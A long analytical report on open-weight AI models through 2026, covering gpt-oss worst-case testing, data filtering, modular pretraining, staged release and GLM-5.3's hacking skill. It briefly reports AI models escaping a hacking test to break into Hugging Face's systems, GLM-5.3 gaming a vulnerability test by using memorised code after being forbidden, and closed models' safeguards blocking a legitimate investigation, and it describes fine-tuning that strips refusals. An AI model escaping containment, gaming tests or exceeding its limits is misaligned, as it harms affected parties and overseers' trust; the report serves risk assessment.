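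A model's quality does not depend on compute alone, though. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about one-eleventh of Epoch's very rough estimate for GPT-5 and slightly less than the Swiss team used for Apertus, a far weaker model. Moonshot's data and methods evidently made a great difference. But K3 is about three times the size of K2.5, and Moonshot will need more chips if it keeps making its models larger.

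### Flagships held back

Before K3 appeared, Alderson argued that open weights were "quietly closing up", because licences were getting stricter and Alibaba was offering some models only through its API. The record since then is mixed.

| Date | Model | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | About 1 trillion | API only |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Published, with limits on hosting companies |
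| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | API at launch; Alibaba promised the weights a week later |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | API only |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | More than any other open model | Published |

Alibaba returned to an earlier practice when it released Qwen4-Max without open weights, since it had also kept Qwen3-Max closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) instead presents the release as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. The difference this time is the model's strength. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max beat both K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

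Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business, so a model available nowhere else brings it customers. Moonshot has no such business and needs other companies' computers. This fits the pattern at Mistral and Meta, which each restrict whatever competes with what they sell. It also suggests that Moonshot might publish less if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and new shareholders may ask why it gives its best model away.

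DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licences more permissive, according to Alderson. But Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the company was raising at least $12 billion in October, with backing from Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. Until then DeepSeek had relied on its founder's money, and outside investors may want a return that open models do not easily provide.

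### American open models

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes how the Chinese lead has brought American companies back to open weights. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The company designed Inkling for customers to adapt and sells a fine-tuning service. Customers who want to adapt a model can use its weights, so publishing them supports the business.

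Nvidia has expanded its Nemotron family for a different reason, which is that good free models encourage companies to buy its chips. It earns money when people run AI on those chips, whoever made the model, so it is a fairly reliable sponsor of open models even if it never sells one. But Nemotron's success would strengthen Nvidia, which already has the most power over AI hardware.

### Whether power has spread or moved

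Customers have gained power. In early 2024, a company that wanted a model close to the best had to rent one from a handful of American firms, on their terms. Now it can also use Chinese models, which it can run on its own machines or rent from several hosts. No government can take back the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, and Moonshot cannot raise the price of using them.

Only a small number of companies can make such models, even now. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax produce most of the leading open models, and they are not fully independent of one another, since Alibaba bought roughly a third of Moonshot in 2024. More companies may join them. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the Chinese technology industry are building models from scratch. AI development is less concentrated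 with eight or ten developers in two countries than with three in one country, but almost all their users still depend on them for the next version.

Outside scrutiny of models has not increased as the choice of models has grown. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose developers disclosed their training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Users of K3 can test how it answers questions about Chinese politics and retrain it if they dislike the results, but they cannot see the training data that shaped those answers.

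The Chinese and American governments have also gained influence. China could tell its companies to stop publishing models, and Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max shows how little warning users would get. The United States can slow the same companies by cutting off their supply of chips. Power over existing models has therefore spread widely, but power over future ones has only partly moved from a few American companies to a larger group that both rival governments can restrain.

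## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing for the worst case before release

Nobody can take back a copy of Kimi K3, which protects the people who use it but is also the main safety objection to open weights. OpenAI had long argued that an API let it respond to misuse, so it had to answer this objection in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. (The names give their rough sizes in billions of weights.) To explain why the models were safe to publish, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result.

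### What a developer gives up on release

Besides filtering requests and closing abusers' accounts, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it if it is faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss. By 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

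Once the weights are public, the developer loses these controls. It can offer a corrected version, but users don't have to install it. Filters that come with the model work only for people who leave them on. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can undo trained refusals by accident, even when someone uses only harmless material.

People without technical skills can use altered models too, because anyone who removes a model's safeguards can upload the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards. They also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

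Users also trick closed models into answering forbidden questions, and the fine-tuning services that some companies sell can weaken the models' refusals. But the developer of a closed model can still act when it discovers the problem.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what society already faces from closed models and older technology. For example, an open model that answers a dangerous question may add little danger if a search engine already answers it. The paper divides the assessment into six steps, and one of its examples is fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent.

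| Step | Findings for fake sexual images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already allowed this, and one chat bot made more than 100,000 such images of women |
| Describe existing defences | Social media companies can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals between sites |
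| Look for evidence of added risk | Open models can depict a specific person and demand less skill than Photoshop, and people have already used them to harm others |
| Ask how easily defences can adapt | The models run on phones, so nobody can stop their spread, but sites can act against versions made for this purpose |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Abusers may move to small or encrypted platforms |

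Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find software vulnerabilities, partly because security teams could use the same models. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

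The six steps help explain why people disagree about open models, since one person may be describing how serious a threat is while another is asking what open models add to it. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one covered every step fully. They acknowledge that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

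A more serious objection is that small increases add up. Suppose experts agree that a score above 60 on some test of dangerous knowledge is unacceptable, and the best open model scores 50. A developer publishes a model that scores 52 and truthfully reports that it adds little. The next developer compares its model with that one and publishes it with a score of 54. By the sixth release the score is 62, although no developer added more than two points.

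Tse and colleagues accept this objection and ask developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. A fixed limit would also stop the drift if developers agreed on one and kept to it. But a developer deciding alone can fairly say that holding back a model achieves little when people can already download an equally strong one. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way to judge a single release, but a poor way to decide where a series of releases should stop.

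### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI considered both a fixed limit and the marginal risk. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

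*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case before release. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and released neither version.

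The four main biology tests covered practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the stages of creating a biological threat. For the one new test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, and twelve experts with doctorates answered some of the questions for comparison.

To test hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used five simulated computer networks and puzzles from security contests, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden code.

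| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed o3 model, rated below High | One point better on one main test, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Worse at finding mistakes in procedures | No human results |

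SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles, but its scores on professional-level puzzles stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking.

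OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

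Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten families of open language models released in 2025 that had been downloaded most as of that October. Only OpenAI had reported testing how dangerous its model could become after someone altered it, though other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

### What the tests could not show

Outsiders cannot fully check the claim that gpt-oss is below High, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. It fully carried out five of the six that METR considered urgent. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds internally before testing, but it did not share them or the reasons for them.

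The review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to improvements the company could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says OpenAI's review of the account did not change its conclusions.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had removed from its early training.

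A bigger problem for any test of this kind is that the tools and data around a model improve after release, even though the weights stay the same. A model that stops a task too early might succeed with better software directing it, and a test from 2025 could not include the tools of 2026. A closed developer can repeat its tests when new tools appear and restrict access if the results are worse. OpenAI can also retest gpt-oss, but it can then only warn people about what it finds.

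Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models the way they fine-tuned gpt-oss. As a result, they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added.

The answer also depends on which attacker the testers imagine. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions left out a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) wants developers to describe the attacker before testing begins, including the attacker's skills, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. He also quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

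The decision to publish gpt-oss looks reasonable on the evidence available in August 2025. Much stronger open models have since appeared, so gpt-oss itself probably adds very little risk today. This is only partly reassuring because, as Wallace and colleagues warned, successive open releases could reach High without any single large jump. They wrote that developers would probably need new kinds of safeguards to keep publishing safely.

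### Removing dangerous material before training

One possible safeguard is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI tried a version of this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving several collections of biology data, but it made little apparent difference. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

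EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the data, they first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strictest filter discarded all the rest. A milder version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

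O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on facts that relate to biological weapons but are harmless in themselves. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects such as law, history and everyday reasoning.

They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken that resistance either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards in the comparison.

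These results are impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend thousands of times as much. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a serious obstacle for such an attacker.

Filtering also fails when the information is in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may give limited extra help. A model that can search through hundreds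 of papers and combine what it finds might help more.

It is unclear why filtering worked so much better here than in gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text than OpenAI, which left about half of some collections in place. They also used much smaller models, and a larger model may be able to work out missing facts from the harmless text that remains. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering matter, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

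### Training removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including researchers who develop vaccines. A developer could train one model with the dangerous material and one without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

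They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but the software mostly adjusts the module, so knowledge of virology collects there. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of that knowledge and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged.

Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked almost as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore through further training. With four modules to keep or delete, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

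The method may also handle badly labelled data better than filtering does. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text, the ordinary filter let sensitive material through, but with this method much of it still ended up in the right module.

They tested models of up to five billion weights, far smaller than K3. Deletion seemed to work better in larger models when each was compared with a model of the same size trained on everything, but the larger models still had more knowledge of the deleted subjects than the smaller ones did. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to teach such a model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

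A developer could release the general model openly and keep the sensitive modules for approved laboratories. Most users would lose very little, and the developer would control less than it would with a fully closed model. But it would still decide who may use AI for advanced virology, and a small university that failed its checks would depend on it much as customers depend on a closed provider.

### Staged release and the problems that remain

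Since no safeguard is reliable yet, recent proposals focus on what developers do before publication. Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a closed developer can rely on monitoring to catch some misuse. They would judge a model by the worst that a well-funded attacker could make of it, and sort models into three groups. Developers would publish the safest models normally and hold back those that cross a red line. They would release models in between in stages, first to approved researchers and auditors, then perhaps through an API, and finally as weights if the earlier stages went well. Z.AI, which co-wrote the proposal, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 in this way.

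Casper and colleagues also favour staged release, because it lets a developer see unexpected uses and improve its safeguards while it still controls the model. The benefit depends on whether the developer is willing to stop before releasing the weights, which will be difficult if it has already announced a date. Releasing the weights in the last stage is as irreversible as releasing them immediately.

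Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Filtering may not work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Researchers have no standard way to test altered models, and a safeguard that survives one kind of alteration often fails against another. Developers also struggle to track their models after release. Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning can erase the hidden marks that identify a model, and tracing how the models on Hugging Face descend from one another would require millions of comparisons.

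Worst-case testing could favour large companies. Few developers have OpenAI's training software or can spend a million dollars imitating an attacker. A test on that scale could add more than a third to the computing cost of training Olmo 3's larger model. Tse and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking for only simplified tests when a model is much less capable than the best closed models. That would spare projects such as OLMo and Apertus the full tests while still requiring them for models like K3.

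These proposals are voluntary, and developers apply very different standards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The paper proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe.

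## GLM-5.3, an open model with advanced hacking ability

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, the model could not fully compromise any simulated computer network without hints. A year later, the Beijing company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, an open model so good at attacking software that Z.AI held back the weights for extra safety checks and published them eleven days later.

An attacker usually needs a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it misbehave, and an exploit is code that uses the mistake, for example to take over the machine. Defenders mostly need to find vulnerabilities, so they can fix them first.

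### How far open models trailed in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June. For each, AISI found the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

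It first gave the models 70 tasks, such as breaking into a website or finding a flaw in a program. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of them, while eight required an expert with ten or more years of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were four months older, and V4-Pro matched one that was five months older.

AISI then ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

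AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no one defending it, so these results don't show that any of the models could defeat a well-guarded company. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar conclusion, judging GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be about the same as that of Opus 4.6.

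The open models were also much cheaper to use.

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on a simulated network | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| A task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| A task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only if some of them get past the steps where others stall.

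### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Suppose a closed model released in April finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. The software's maker needs until July to write and test a fix, and the slowest hospitals install it in November. If an open model with the same skill appears ten months after the closed one, in February, every hospital has already installed the fix. If it appears after four months, in August, the slowest hospitals are exposed for three months.

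Defenders can use this time only if they have access to the closed model. Anthropic tried to give them access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It limited the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers.

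Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. If AI makes this faster and easier, users have less time to install each fix, however early the maker wrote it.

AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. GLM-5.3 nearly did so within five months.

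### Z.AI's announcement and its own scores

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to the company's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvements came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Even so, the company says the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected, especially in building exploits.

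| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Share of known vulnerabilities the model can find and trigger | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Average progress towards a complete exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym | Successful exploits in 869 tasks, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 293 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

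By these figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Z.AI adjusted ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for how fast each model produces text, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze. Z.AI also does not list the closed models among those it ran itself on this test, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

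A developer's own scores deserve some suspicion, but Z.AI's can be partly checked against separate measurements by CAISI. Z.AI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 32%. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured 21.4%, three points below Z.AI's figure.

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June onwards. That training alone more than doubled the model's exploit score. AISI and CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 only as released, whereas OpenAI had tested gpt-oss by trying to train it into a better hacker. The AISI and CAISI results were accurate for the released model but understated what a skilled developer could make of it. Few criminals could repeat Z.AI's training, though, because the company built a large collection of practice tasks for it.

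### Eleven days of restricted access

Z.AI said it would publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement, once it had tested the model further and strengthened its safeguards. Until then, it limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme described in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying a weight release for safety reasons. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

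Z.AI did delay the release, but not for long. It published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, whereas OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2. Z.AI had also set the deadline before the extra checks began, which made it harder to stop the release. Baptista and Chen list three protections that Z.AI said it had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the model after release.

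Early reports disagreed about what Z.AI had released, partly because there are two models. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to its download page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has about 321 billion and was released under the plain MIT licence. At four bits per weight, the full model takes up roughly 377 gigabytes and would fit on two Nvidia B300 chips, which a criminal group could rent.

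The full model has its own licence, which noze describes as almost identical to the MIT licence except for one condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion in any 12 months, must pass a security review by Z.AI before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The threshold is 500 times higher than the one in Kimi K3's licence, so it affects only very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which are also the hosts most likely to have security teams already.

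### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language review of the evidence (Blanco, 2026), reports that CAISI placed the model about four months behind the leading American ones.

The assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how CAISI makes such estimates. CAISI used ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. CAISI also used 285 hard puzzles from a hacking course. It then statistically combined these results with older ones on a single scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of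 solving a task. Finally, it looked for the American model with a similar score.

Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is too small to mean much, since two models with the same true success rate of 13% would differ by six or more exploits in over half of such comparisons.

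Fasano and colleagues also drew 100 tasks at random from an internal test based on flaws in open-source programs. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. In another trial, a human expert worked with GLM-5.3 for a day but gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. In another case, an exploit for a flaw that was already public cost $20.40. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

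Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it gains if customers or lawmakers see open models as dangerous, so its findings are worth checking against other sources. Some confirmation comes from CAISI, which does not sell models and agreed that no open model was better at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic's main finding is also slightly awkward for the company, because it means a free model nearly equals one that Anthropic had considered too risky to sell widely.

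But by the time GLM-5.3 reached the level that had alarmed people in April, Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest closed model. In Z.AI's own table, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

### Long attacks and remembered code

Most of these tests concern single programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required several connected stages. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three at least once. It moved between machines, wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed.

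Irregular had not seen an open model do better, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular first saw comparable progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were released. This suggests open models lag further behind in long attacks than in building single exploits. AISI saw the same pattern with GLM-5.2, although neither tester used many scenarios.

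Irregular also found a problem with tests of how well models find vulnerabilities. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled the program's original code from training, which can make a planted flaw stand out. GLM-5.3 sometimes used remembered code even after Irregular had forbidden it. A high score on such a test may therefore exaggerate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen. Anthropic's browser trial does not have this problem because nobody had known about the flaws beforehand.

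### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in a post quoted in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own closed models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was running them.

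Joshua Saxe had made a more detailed case for worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He describes online crime as an economy in which some people sell access to hacked companies, others sell tools, and others move the money. Few of these businesses are limited by a single hard task, so a model can help them without inventing brilliant exploits. It can do a lot of ordinary work cheaply and in private, with a few criminals supervising teams of AI agents. If Saxe is right, GLM-5.2 was already good enough to make a difference to criminals, and exploit tests leave out much of the danger.

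Open models also help defenders, especially those who can't get access to closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never get approval, but can run GLM-5.3 or pay a host a few dollars to run it. Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

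After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with American closed models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigating an attack requires much the same help as planning one, so the lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to criminals.

Defenders also have to check the flaws that AI models find, however, and this takes people's time. Z.AI says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux. In the research behind CyberGym, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), people went through 759 crashes by hand and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, while maintainers have to check every finding and then persuade everyone to update.

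A Lawfare newsletter argues that trying to keep such models away from criminals is futile and that governments should focus on securing computer systems. This is sensible advice about GLM-5.3, which nobody can withdraw now, but it is less convincing about models that don't exist yet. As the hospital example shows, delaying criminals' access by even a few months can determine whether a fix arrives before an attack, provided that defenders have the stronger model in the meantime.

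### What the lack of known attacks can show

Lambert made the strongest reply to these warnings on 6 October. As Blanco reports, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people associated with Mythos, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that anything had changed. Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He concluded that if Mythos itself had leaked, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden leap. He also argued that most known attacks involving AI have been publicly attributed to closed models rather than open ones.

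In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. This doesn't establish that the attack used an open-weight model, because an agent is only the software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model.

The lack of reported attacks using GLM-5.3 is better evidence that few occurred if investigators are likely to trace attacks to the model and say so publicly. Suppose criminals carried out six serious attacks with GLM-5.3 in the six weeks between its release and Lambert's post. If investigators publicly named the model in half of such cases, the chance of hearing about none would be under 2%, and the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than six attacks. If they named it in only one case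 in twenty, that chance would be 74%, and the lack of reports would be weak evidence.

The lower rate seems closer to the truth for open models. A company such as Anthropic can read its customers' requests, and Anthropic has published accounts of attackers it caught. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, no AI company sees the requests. Investigators have the malicious code and the network records, which may not reveal who or what wrote the code. This would also explain why most publicly reported cases involve closed models.

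Six weeks is also a short time. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Lambert admitted that he had much to learn about how the security world works and that it would take years to know the true answer.

His observation still counts against the most alarming predictions. Security companies would have noticed a sudden worldwide wave of break-ins even if they did not know which model was responsible. But a moderate rise in ordinary crime, which is what Saxe expects, could easily have gone unnoticed in that time. Researchers could look for such a rise by measuring how soon attackers start exploiting a flaw after its fix is released, because that does not require knowing which model the attackers used.

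## How governments have treated open weights

Z.AI decided for itself when to publish GLM-5.3 and which checks to run first. European and American lawmakers have argued since 2023 about whether developers of open models should have that freedom. They have mostly asked less of these developers than of those who build closed models. In July 2026 American officials threatened action against Chinese developers, but two weeks later the White House left open models out of its new testing scheme.

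### Three early decisions

| Decision | What it asked of an open developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | A copyright policy and a public summary of training data; further duties for the largest models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, passed in August 2024 | A safety plan, audits and the ability to shut down copies under its control | Vetoed; a milder law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 |
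| Report by the US agency NTIA, July 2024 | Nothing | The order behind it is cancelled, but government testing of open models continues |

In the last weeks of negotiation on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, which people adapt to many tasks, and proposed voluntary codes instead. Mistral, whose advisers and shareholders included the former French digital minister Cédric O, lobbied for the same outcome. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should cover products rather than the models inside them. The final Act regulates the models too, but has lighter requirements for open ones.

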